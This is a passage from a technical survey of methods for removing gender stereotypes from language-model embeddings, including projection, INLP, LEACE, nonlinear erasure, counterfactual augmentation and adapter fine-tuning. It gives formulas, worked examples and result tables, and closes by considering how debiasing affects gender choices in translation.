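The clustering result probably overstates how much stereotype is left. The most extreme words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "training_camp" and "journeyman" on the other, so the algorithm may partly be separating clothing and motherhood from sport. The occupations are better evidence that some stereotype remains. "Nurse" is no longer close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that screens job applications could learn from biased hiring decisions to give lower scores to this whole group of words, without using any explicitly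 gendered words.

### Why one direction is not enough

Take two words with vectors a and b, and a gender direction v of length 1. Projection changes the distance between them as follows:

‖a′ − b′‖² = ‖a − b‖² − ⟨a − b, v⟩²

If both words have the same gender component, the last term is zero and projection does not change the distance between them. "Nurse" and "receptionist" therefore remain neighbours.

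Suppose the first number of each vector is its gender component and the second reflects some other difference between the jobs, such as how often texts mention caring for people. Let "nurse" be (1, 3), "receptionist" (1, 2) and "engineer" (−1, −3). Before projection, "nurse" is 1 away from "receptionist" and about 6.3 away from "engineer". Projection sets the first number to zero, which changes these distances to 1 and 6. The sign of the second number still shows which words leaned towards women before projection.

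### INLP

An obvious reply is to remove the second direction as well, then a third, and to let a classifier find them. This is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It works in a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. With two genders, it has one weight vector w and decides by the value of ⟨w, x⟩.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors for which ⟨w, x⟩ = 0, by subtracting its component along w.
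3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It has to find a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

On GloVe, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, and clusters no longer matched the words' original gender lean. Learning the directions mattered as well as removing more of them. The classifier's accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, but 80.7% when Ravfogel and colleagues instead removed ten directions derived from hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he".

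The neighbours changed much less. The correlation between an occupation's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A small neural network, which can also learn curved boundaries, still recovered the words' gender lean with 85.0% accuracy.

To test INLP on contextual vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into one vector, and a linear classifier predicted the profession from it. They measured bias by the true positive rate (TPR) gap, which is the difference between the share of women and the share of men in a profession whom the classifier assigns to it correctly. They combined the 28 gaps by taking their root mean square. INLP reduced this figure from 0.184 to 0.095, but profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. INLP ran for 300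 rounds, each of which removed one direction from vectors with only 768 dimensions.

Many of INLP's rounds of projection may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the word-embedding experiment with a single projection, along the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. This prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, though INLP got better WEAT scores.

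### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the difference between averages is the right thing to remove. Let X be the vector and Z the gender label. They showed that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss such as the usual cross-entropy, exactly when

Cov(X, Z) = 0,

which means that no number in the vector is correlated with gender. An equivalent condition is that women and men have the same average vector, E[X | Z = woman] = E[X | Z = man]. This property is called linear guardedness.

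The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average vector, so if women and men share an average vector, every linear score has the same average for both groups. With a convex loss, such a score can't have a lower average loss than a constant score equal to that average.

Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average. It centres the data, rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening), finds the part correlated with gender, reverses the rescaling, and subtracts the result. In symbols,

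r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

where W does the whitening, W⁺ undoes it, and P projects onto the directions that are correlated with gender after whitening. With two genders there is only one such direction. If d is the difference between the group averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors, and Σ is invertible, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

LEACE therefore subtracts a multiple of d, as ordinary projection does, but chooses the multiple differently. Suppose each vector has two uncorrelated numbers, with averages of zero and variances of 1 and 9, and d = (1, 1). For the vector (0, 3), ordinary projection subtracts 1.5 × d and gives (−1.5, 1.5). LEACE relies mostly on the first number, because the difference of 1 between the groups is larger relative to that number's variation. It subtracts only 0.3 × d and gives (−0.3, 2.7). Both methods make the group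 averages equal, but the average squared change over the whole dataset is 5 for ordinary projection and 1.8 for LEACE.

On the biographies, LEACE reduced the TPR gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction. The guarantee applies to all the biographies together, so the average vectors of male and female nurses can still differ, and a refitted classifier can use that difference.

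LEACE also gives a practical way to edit every layer of a Transformer. Belrose and colleagues fit the edit at one layer, apply it, run the edited vectors through the next layer, and fit again, so the directions do not become outdated as those of Liang, Dufter and Schütze did. Their experiment erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, rather than gender. The prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, and to 3.24 with a method that leaves out the whitening. Small changes matter because the remaining layers keep their old weights. The procedure needed up to 500 gigabytes of storage, or extra computing time to recalculate the vectors for each layer.

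### New data

LEACE makes the averages equal on the data used to fit it, but they may differ slightly on other data. In many earlier tests, researchers fitted the edit and trained the gender classifier on the same biographies, where LEACE is guaranteed to succeed.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used three separate sets: one to fit the edit, one to train the linear classifiers that look for gender and profession, and one to test them. These are their results for BERT's vectors of the biographies:

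| Direction removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 74.7% |
| Weights of a gender classifier | 98.7% | 74.5% |
| Difference between averages, ordinary projection | 58.6% | 73.5% |
| Difference between averages, LEACE | 58.6% | 73.5% |
| (Always guessing the largest group) | 53.5% | 30.0% |

After LEACE, gender can still be predicted about five percentage points more accurately than by guessing. This is a large improvement on 99.1%, but the erasure is incomplete. The result was worse, at 68.5%, in a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions.

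Projecting out the direction defined by a gender classifier's weights, which amounts to one round of INLP, removes little of the gender information. Gender can be predicted with 99.3% accuracy from that direction alone and with 98.7% accuracy from the rest of the vector. BERT evidently stores the information more than once, which explains why INLP needs so many rounds.

Ordinary projection and LEACE get the same scores because both delete only the direction d, and a newly trained linear classifier can compensate for any other difference between them. The advantage of LEACE is therefore in models whose later layers are not retrained.

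### Nonlinear classifiers

A classifier that can draw curved boundaries may still distinguish two groups whose averages are equal. Suppose that along some direction women's vectors lie at −2 and 2, and men's at −1 and 1, with equal numbers at each point. Both groups average zero, so no linear classifier can separate them, but a nonlinear one can identify the gender every time from the distance to zero. The later layers of a Transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use this kind of information.

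Belrose and colleagues suspected that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors would require detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. The newest methods get fairly close in practice. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train two small neural networks together. An encoder turns the original vector into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the vector from the code and the gender label. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for statistical dependence between the code and gender, including nonlinear dependence.

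They compared this with *Obliviator* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), the strongest earlier nonlinear method, which has versions with and without profession labels. To test for remaining gender information, they trained neural networks with five hidden layers, three times each, and kept the highest accuracy. Always guessing "man" would give 53.7% accuracy.

| Model that produced the vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
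|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, the result was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The new method never uses these labels. Its longest training run on BERT's vectors took about nine minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, compared with about 25 minutes for Obliviator. The comparison uses the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. A noticeable amount of gender information also remains in the LLaMA result.

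Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect, the code is fully independent of gender, and everything else in the original vector is also independent of gender. Real training only approximates the first two conditions. Biographies don't meet the third, because women and men are unevenly distributed across professions.

A translation decoder also could not use the code directly, because it expects vectors of the original kind. Converting the code back into such a vector requires giving the decoder network a gender again, and the reconstruction errors can be serious. Simai and colleagues encountered such errors when they used the method to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. Feeding the model reconstructed vectors at every step raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807, which made the text unusable. Encoding and decoding the vectors without changing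 the concept did similar damage. A larger code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions in the text, brought perplexity down to 10.9.

### Without gender labels

INLP, LEACE and the nonlinear methods need a gender label for each training example. Biographies usually reveal gender through pronouns, but many datasets have no gender labels, and privacy law may prevent people from collecting them.

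*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with what users write about themselves. The data come from four Stack Exchange forums, where a classifier predicts whether an answer is helpful. A language model turns each answer into a vector x and its author's profile into a vector h. The method, H-SAL, averages xhᵀ over all users, uses the resulting matrix to find the directions in x that vary most strongly with the profiles, and projects out 50 of them.

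For gender, the results are weak. These are averages over BERT and two larger models, with the TPR gap in percentage points:

| Forum | No erasure | Gender labels | Profiles (H-SAL) | 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| SuperUser | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| English | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 11.7 |

Profiles worked better than labels on three of the four forums, but on SuperUser random directions did almost as well. H-SAL also lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points on a task where the unedited classifiers were right only 54–59% of the time. The test may be a poor one for gender, because Shao and colleagues inferred each user's gender by matching display names to lists of babies' names from England and Wales, which must produce some mistakes. For reputation on the site, which they could measure directly,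 H-SAL reduced the gap on StackOverflow from 8.6 to 0.3. Profiles can replace labels for some attributes, but the evidence for gender is weak.

### What else disappears

Erasing gender also removes part of whatever is correlated with it. Suppose 10% of the women in a dataset are nurses, but only 1% of the men. Let a be the average vector of nurses and b the average vector of everyone else, and suppose that within each of these two groups women and men have the same average. Then

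average over women = 0.10a + 0.90b

average over men = 0.01a + 0.99b

difference = 0.09(a − b).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. One way to achieve this is to make a equal to b, but then nurses have the same average vector as everyone else, and no linear classifier can identify them. The other way is to keep a and b different and let the averages of women and men differ within the professions, so that the differences cancel out over the whole dataset.

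He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a two-way task and a two-way attribute are statistically associated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each class of the task while keeping any linear information about the task. Their experiments use images. In photographs of celebrities, LEACE left the attribute detectable within classes for all four vision models they tried, and accuracy on the main task fell by about as much as their formula predicted from the data before erasure.

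LEACE lowers profession accuracy on the biographies by only a point or two because it removes one direction out of 768, and professions differ along many others. Gender and profession information still overlap measurably. When Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to erase profession from BERT's vectors, the accuracy of a gender classifier fell from 99.1% to 84.9%.

Nonlinear erasure has the same problem. Simai and colleagues simulated data with three hidden properties and made one of them increasingly dependent on the concept to be erased. The method kept the two unrelated properties almost perfectly. It gradually lost the third as the dependence grew, but still kept most of that property when the dependence was moderate.

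Another option is to erase gender within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues do this by training each INLP classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession. A version of LEACE developed by He and colleagues equalises the averages within each class, and on chest X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost. In the example, this version leaves a and b apart, so a classifier can still recognise nurses and predict that a nurse is probably a woman.

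He and colleagues aim to protect privacy, so that guess is acceptable to them because it reveals nothing beyond what the diagnosis or profession already implies. In a translation system, guessing gender from an occupation word is the stereotype. Removing the occupation information can't solve this, because the system needs it to translate a word like "nurse".

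## How does fine-tuning remove stereotypes and keep gendered meaning?

Projection and erasure edit a model's vectors after the model has computed them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that it computes less stereotyped vectors. Kaneko and Bollegala designed a two-part loss for this. One part penalizes gender information in the vectors for occupations, and the other keeps the vectors in sentences with words such as "she" and "father" close to their original values.

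### The two losses

The method starts from a list of attribute words and a list of target words. Kaneko and Bollegala collect sentences that contain a word from either list and skip any sentence with several attribute words or several target words. For each attribute word a, they average its vectors at layer i over all its sentences, which gives one vector vᵢ(a). If Eᵢ(t, x) is the vector at layer i for target word t in sentence x, the first loss is

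Lᵢ = Σ ⟨vᵢ(a), Eᵢ(t, x)⟩²

summed over all target words t, all their sentences x and all attribute words a. It reaches zero only when the vector of every occupation, in every sentence, is at right angles to the average vector of every gendered word.

The second loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose vectors are Eᵢ⁰:

L_reg = Σ ‖Eᵢ(w, x) − Eᵢ⁰(w, x)‖²

This sum runs over all sentences x that contain an attribute word, all words w in those sentences and all layers i. The total is

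L = αLᵢ + βL_reg

with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, which Kaneko and Bollegala found by trying values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1.

In an example with one occupation, one gendered word and one layer, suppose the inner product between "nurse" and the average vector of "she" is 0.3. Before training, nothing has moved, so the total is 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. If a training step lowers the inner product to 0.1 but moves the vector of "she" by a distance of 0.1, the total falls to 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.010, so the step is an improvement. If the same step moves "she" by 0.2, the total rises to 0.002 + 0.032 = 0.034, and training will avoid it. The step breaks even when "she" moves by about 0.14.

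The two losses can conflict. The selection rule, as Kaneko and Bollegala state it, allows a sentence with one word from each list, such as "She is a nurse". In that sentence, the first loss penalizes gender information in the embedding of "nurse", while the second penalizes changes to the embedding of every word, including "nurse".

The first loss also penalises components unrelated to gender. Suppose "she" is (3, 1) and "he" is (3, −1), where the first number is a component that all words share. An "engineer" at (3, 0) has no gender component, but its inner product with each of them is 9. The loss falls to zero only if the first number of "engineer" does too. Ethayarajh found that real contextual vectors share a large common component. Kaneko and Bollegala plotted how similar each occupation was to the average feminine and masculine vectors, on scales where 1 is the similarity of gendered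 words themselves. Before debiasing, occupations lay near 1 on both scales. They interpreted this as strong gender information, but a component common to all words would produce the same result.

### Six settings

Kaneko and Bollegala apply the first loss in six settings. They apply it at all layers, only the first or only the last, and in each case either to the target word's own vector (token level) or to the vectors of all tokens in its sentence (sentence level). The second loss always covers all layers.

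These are the results for the smaller BERT. The three SEAT tests contrast careers with family (SEAT-6), mathematics with the arts (SEAT-7) and science with the arts (SEAT-8). The task score is an average over five language-understanding tasks from GLUE.

| Setting | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | Significant tests | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 2 | 75.8 |
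| All layers, token | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 2 | 74.9 |
| All layers, sentence | 1.13 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 1 | 69.9 |
| Last layer, token | 1.02 | −1.18 | 0.47 | 2 | 75.2 |
| Last layer, sentence | 1.51 | −0.60 | 1.52 | 2 | 75.6 |
| First layer, token | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 2 | 75.0 |
| First layer, sentence | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 2 | 74.3 |

Kaneko and Bollegala prefer the first setting, which applies the loss to individual tokens at all layers. For BERT, it lowers the score on the careers-and-family test, SEAT-6, by about a third, but the same two tests remain significant. This drop is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose their training settings using development data from SEAT-6. Applying the loss to whole sentences at the last layer made two of the three associations much stronger.

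### Results on five models

Kaneko and Bollegala took their sentences from a corpus of English news commentary. Of these, 11,023 had a feminine word, 42,489 had a masculine word and 34,148 had a stereotyped target word. They held back 1,000 of each kind to monitor training, which ran on a single consumer graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti.

The corpus has almost four masculine sentences for every feminine one. This imbalance matters less than it would in translation data, because the first loss uses one average vector per gendered word. A word's frequency therefore affects only how accurate its average is. The second loss, however, sums over sentences, so it puts more weight on preserving masculine contexts than feminine ones.

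As a control, they repeated the training with target and attribute words drawn at random from the two lists combined.

| Model | Significant SEAT tests: original, debiased, random words | Task score: original, debiased, random words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2, 2, 1 | 75.8, 74.9, 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 3, 1, 3 | 80.6, 68.7, 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 2, 0, 2 | 79.2, 67.5, 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 2, 1, 2 | 70.9, 71.5, 71.6 |
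| ELECTRA | 1, 0, 2 | 72.0, 73.6, 72.6 |

Across the five models, 10 of the 15 tests showed significant bias before training, 4 did after debiasing, and 10 did after training with random words. The choice of words therefore matters, although on BERT the random words left fewer significant results than the chosen ones. The count of 4 somewhat understates the remaining bias. DistilBERT's scores on the mathematics and science tests went from 0.31 and 0.74 to −0.83 and −0.66, which are sizeable associations in the opposite direction that the significance test does not detect.

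RoBERTa and ALBERT lost about 12 points of task performance. RoBERTa's accuracy in judging whether film reviews are positive fell from 93.8% to 78.1%. Training with random words did similar damage, so the loss does not seem specific to removing gender. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning, which would make this a case of catastrophic forgetting. Losing the shared component may also contribute, since training at right angles to any common words removes it.

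The small gains for DistilBERT and ELECTRA come from one task, the Winograd schema test, whose development set has only 71 examples. Without it, their scores fall by 0.4 and 0.8 points.

### The comparison on inference

Kaneko and Bollegala also ran Dev and colleagues' inference test, in which "neutral" is always the right answer. They compared their method with Dev and colleagues' projection at BERT's input layer. All figures are percentages.

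| Method | Average probability of "neutral" | "Neutral" is the most likely answer | Probability of "neutral" at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 |
| Random words | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 |
| Input-layer projection | 85.5 | 97.3 | 88.3 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, token | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 |

Fine-tuning did better on two measures, and projection did better on one by half a point. Both methods kept accuracy on ordinary inference sentences within 0.2 points of the original. The random-word control did as well as projection on the first measure, so about 3.5 of the 5.5 points that fine-tuning gained there may not come from the choice of words. BERT started at 82.3 here, about twice the score that Dev and colleagues reported for it, which left much less bias to remove.

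### Does the gendered meaning survive?

The second loss is supposed to protect words such as "she", but average task scores are a poor measure of whether it does, because much of the test data has nothing to do with women or occupations. For example, only 174 of the 1,043 development sentences in CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, contain a feminine word.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, therefore scored the sentences with gendered words separately. They tested BERT on nine tasks, comparing the 2021 method with training on gender-swapped text. With the 2021 method, CoLA performance fell by 0.32 points on all sentences and by 0.86 on those with feminine words. With gender-swapping, it fell by 1.36 and 3.42 points. In all nine tasks, both methods reduced performance more on the feminine subset than on the full set.

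However, the sorting looks crude. It counted a masculine word in 5,371 of the 5,463 examples of one question-answering task, so many that the program may have matched "he" inside "the". The feminine subset could have a similar problem with "her" inside "there". The pattern is consistent enough to suggest that some gendered meaning is lost, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain, and most are below one point for the 2021 method.

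*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* reports a similar drawback for a different way of training BERT. Performance rose by 0.8% on film reviews but fell by about 3% on CoLA. One suggested reason is that CoLA contains sentences like "Harry coughed himself into a fit", and the training could not distinguish men's names from women's.

### Does the bias stay away?

Users normally fine-tune a debiased model again for their own task. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested whether the model stays debiased afterward. They applied three methods to seven models: the 2021 method, training on gender-swapped text, and training with stronger dropout. All three used the same news corpus. Dropout sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training, which may weaken associations between words.

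All three methods reduced bias on intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning for a task, the debiased models were less biased than the originals in judging how similar two sentences are, but more biased in inference and in predicting professions from biographies. The smaller BERT, debiased with the 2021 method, became less biased on every intrinsic measure but more biased on every extrinsic one.

Part of the reason is the task data. The inference data contain 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones, and the labels can be biased too. In two of the models, measured every 500 steps during task training, bias rose in both the original and the debiased versions. Bias could also rise in translation, because a debiased encoder would normally be trained further on parallel text with the same surplus of masculine words.

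### Gender-swapped text

A simpler fine-tuning method, counterfactual augmentation, keeps the model's ordinary training objective and changes the text. The model learns to predict missing words in gender-swapped sentences, and no loss term specifies which associations to keep. If "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" occur equally often, "nurse" is no longer associated with one pronoun more than the other in the training text.

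Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, compared two ways of training on swapped sentences from English Wikipedia. One-sided training continues from an existing model and uses only the swapped sentences, while two-sided training starts from scratch and uses both the original and the swapped sentences. One-sided training changed the associations more, but sometimes reversed them.

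Two-sided training of the larger BERT took a million steps and 36 hours on an 8×16 array of Google's TPU chips. Webster and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the model's tendency to link "she" to it. The correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.25, while accuracy on ordinary pronoun resolution fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. In a similar test based on sentence similarity, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.06, though results varied widely between runs. The training did not help on biographies.

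Swapping gendered words had less effect on bias tied to words missing from the swapping list. Webster and colleagues also counted how many words the model filled in significantly more often for one gender, in templates such as "Maria studied ___ at college". Swapping reduced the count from 1.0 to 0.1 per template when the person was described by a gendered noun like "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 when the template used a first name, which was not on the list.

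They then swapped names beginning with A to M and tested names beginning with N to Z. Replacing each name with one of a randomly chosen gender reduced the count from 3.9 to 1.2 for the swapped names, and from 2.5 to 2.0 for the others. The effect spreads to words outside the list, but it is much smaller for them.

Stronger dropout doesn't require a list. It took 3.5 hours and reduced the pronoun correlation to 0.10 and the count for names to 0.7, but pronoun accuracy fell to 0.88.

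Webster and colleagues found that their models resisted relearning bias during task training, which seems to contradict the 2022 results of Kaneko and colleagues. But the training differed considerably, and a million steps on balanced text may have a more lasting effect than a short extra phase on a news corpus. *The MultiBERTs (2021)* uses an intermediate option, training existing models on swapped text for another 50,000 steps.

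Swapping can also produce nonsense. Kaneko and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that it turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant", so the model loses correct information about gender. The measured benefit also depends on the test. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) continued training BERT on swapped Wikipedia text. The average size of its SEAT effects rose from 0.620 to 0.722, which suggests more bias. On StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions, the share of cases where BERT scored the stereotypical completion higher fell from 60.3% to 59.6%, closer to the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

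### Training few parameters

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights costs memory and risks forgetting. Parameter-efficient methods freeze the original weights and train a small addition. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) tried three kinds on gender-swapped Wikipedia text. The best was the adapter, a small network in each layer that changes the layer's vectors H to

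H + f(H·W_down)·W_up

where f is a simple nonlinear function. For BERT, W_down compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 16, and W_up expands the result back to 768. The two matrices have 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576 weights. With 784 further constants per layer, the 12 layers have 304,320 trainable parameters, less than 0.3% of BERT's 110 million.

The comparison used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. On both, the score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, ideally 50. These are averages over five training runs:

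| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.3 | 60.3 | 5.2 |
| BERT, all weights | 56.1 | 56.4 | 5.5 |
| BERT, adapter | 51.7 | 56.0 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 29.7 |
| GPT-2, all weights | 55.9 | 61.9 | 81.8 |
| GPT-2, adapter | 52.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 |

The adapter removed more bias than full fine-tuning and damaged the model's predictions much less, especially in GPT-2. But it did not protect factual knowledge any better. On one set of questions, BERT's ten most likely answers included the right one 28.7% of the time before training, 21.4% after full fine-tuning and 22.0% with the adapter.

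Parameter-efficient methods saved a modest amount of computing. Training BERT with them took 4–5 hours and 12–17 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 6 hours and 19 gigabytes for full fine-tuning. Both approaches fit on one graphics card. The parameter-efficient methods update only a small part of the model, but they still have to run all of it on every sentence.

*PEFTDebias (2023)* first learns a separate set of debiasing parameters from gender-swapped text, then keeps them in the model during fine-tuning for a task. This is meant to stop the model from relearning bias from biased task data.

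### Context-aware augmentation

The damage from swapping may arise because swapped sentences do not resemble the model's original training text. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) try to make these sentences more natural by swapping the gendered words, then having a larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each sentence with more context.

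The smaller model may be uncertain about the meaning of some rewritten sentences. To measure this, the researchers sample several versions of each sentence, group versions that entail one another, and calculate the uncertainty from the groups' probabilities. They drop the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty and fine-tune on the rest, which come from the same news corpus that Kaneko and Bollegala used.

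| Model and training text | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| BERT, context-aware | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, context-aware | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 |

The language score is the percentage of StereoSet examples in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to an unrelated one. Context-aware training improves on plain swapping mainly by avoiding most of the loss in this score. It also removes slightly more bias on three of the four measures. After fine-tuning for specific tasks, context-aware training reduced BERT's bias more than plain swapping did on sentence similarity, but only about as much on inference and biographies.

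Parihar and colleagues did not compare their method with the loss of Kaneko and Bollegala, so we can't tell from these results which is better. They also found less bias in T5, an encoder–decoder like most translation models, but did not test T5 on translation. Rewriting the corpus with an eight-billion-parameter model also takes more computation than plain swapping.

### Acmite

*Acmite*, by Lan, Cheng and colleagues (October 2026), also applies the idea of two opposing losses, but to larger models that generate text. It works with stereotypes expressed as statements instead of lists of words. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extracted 3,953 of these statements from two existing collections of biased sentences and paired each with a fair version. For example, it paired the claim that women lack technical competence with a statement that competence depends on individual skills.

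Training uses 3,704 neutral tasks. For each task, the model predicts the answer three times: with nothing added, with a related stereotype added to the input, and with the fair version added. The loss is

L = L_anchor + λ₁L_MI + λ₂L_dir

L_anchor rewards the model for giving a neutral answer to the plain task, which preserves its normal behaviour. L_MI penalises differences between predictions made with and without the stereotype, which trains the model to ignore it. L_dir moves the prediction made with the stereotype towards the one made with the fair version. The differences are measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix.

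At run time, a small separate model compares the input with the stored stereotypes. The adapter switches on only if the input's cosine similarity to one of them is at least 0.60.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before and after | StereoSet, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1, 55.6 | 67.5, 64.4 | 73.1, 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5, 56.3 | 67.5, 67.0 | 68.2, 68.1 |
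| Llama 3.1-8B | 63.4, 59.4 | 70.7, 68.1 | 75.5, 74.3 |

General ability is the average score on tests of science questions, school mathematics and everyday physical reasoning. The reductions in bias are moderate, and very small for Qwen3. Stronger interventions can severely damage the model's abilities. In the same comparison, BiasEdit, a 2025 method that edits selected weights, lowered Phi-4-mini's CrowS-Pairs score to 53.3, but also lowered its score on science questions from 61.3 to 37.7.

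The good scores for general ability depend on the switch. With the adapter always on, Phi-4-mini scored 69.2 on physical reasoning, compared with 76.9 with the switch and 77.2 for the original model. The switch activated the adapter for only 9% of these questions and about 1% of the science and mathematics questions. The adapter is usually active on inputs about women and men, so performance on those inputs may drop in ways that these tests hardly measure. Similarly, BERT's average scores did not reveal its losses on gendered sentences.

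Llama's mathematics score fell from 84.2 to 80.9. The switch does not depend on the language model, so it should activate the adapter for about 1% of the problems with Llama too. Changes to so few answers cannot explain a drop of more than three points, and some of it must have another cause, such as variation between runs.

### What data the methods need

None of these methods uses translations. They work with English text alone, and none requires people to label sentences by gender.

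| Method | Text | Other material | Reported hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Bollegala | 87,660 news sentences | Lists of gendered words and occupations | One GTX 1080 Ti |
| Two-sided swapping (Webster and colleagues) | Wikipedia and a swapped copy | Pairs of gendered words | 8×16 TPUs, 36 hours |
| Adapter (Xie and Lukasiewicz) | A fifth of the augmented Wikipedia | Pairs of gendered words | One 24-gigabyte card, 4–5 hours |
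| Context-aware swapping (Parihar and colleagues) | News commentary, swapped and rewritten | Pairs of gendered words and a larger language model | Not comparable |
| Acmite (Lan and colleagues) | 3,704 generated tasks | Two collections of stereotypes and a larger language model | One RTX 6000 Ada |

Text is therefore easy to obtain, since it does not have to mention women and men equally often, but word lists are harder to come by. The lists cover only two genders in all these studies, and they are hard to adapt to languages with grammatical gender, where swapping a single word is not enough. Kaneko and Bollegala's loss needs no swapping, but it assumes that every word is either gendered by meaning or should be neutral. German "Ärztin" names an occupation and also means that the doctor is a woman, so it fits neither list.

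## What happens when the embeddings inside a translation system are debiased?

A system needs the gender of "her" to translate "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" correctly into German, so erasing gender from its embeddings should make its translations worse. But erasure could also improve them, because the embedding of "doctor" carries a gender stereotype that is wrong in this sentence. If erasure weakens the stereotype more than it weakens the gender information in "her", the system can use the pronoun to choose the correct gender for "doctor".

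Suppose the decoder chooses between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" by adding up the evidence from each word, with positive numbers favouring the masculine. If "doctor" contributes 2 and "her" contributes −1.5, the total is 0.5 and the system picks the masculine form despite the pronoun. If debiasing reduces the contribution of "doctor" to 0.5, the total becomes −1 and the system picks the feminine form. But if debiasing erases gender from every token, neither word contributes anything, and the system picks whichever form was more common in its training data, usually the masculine.

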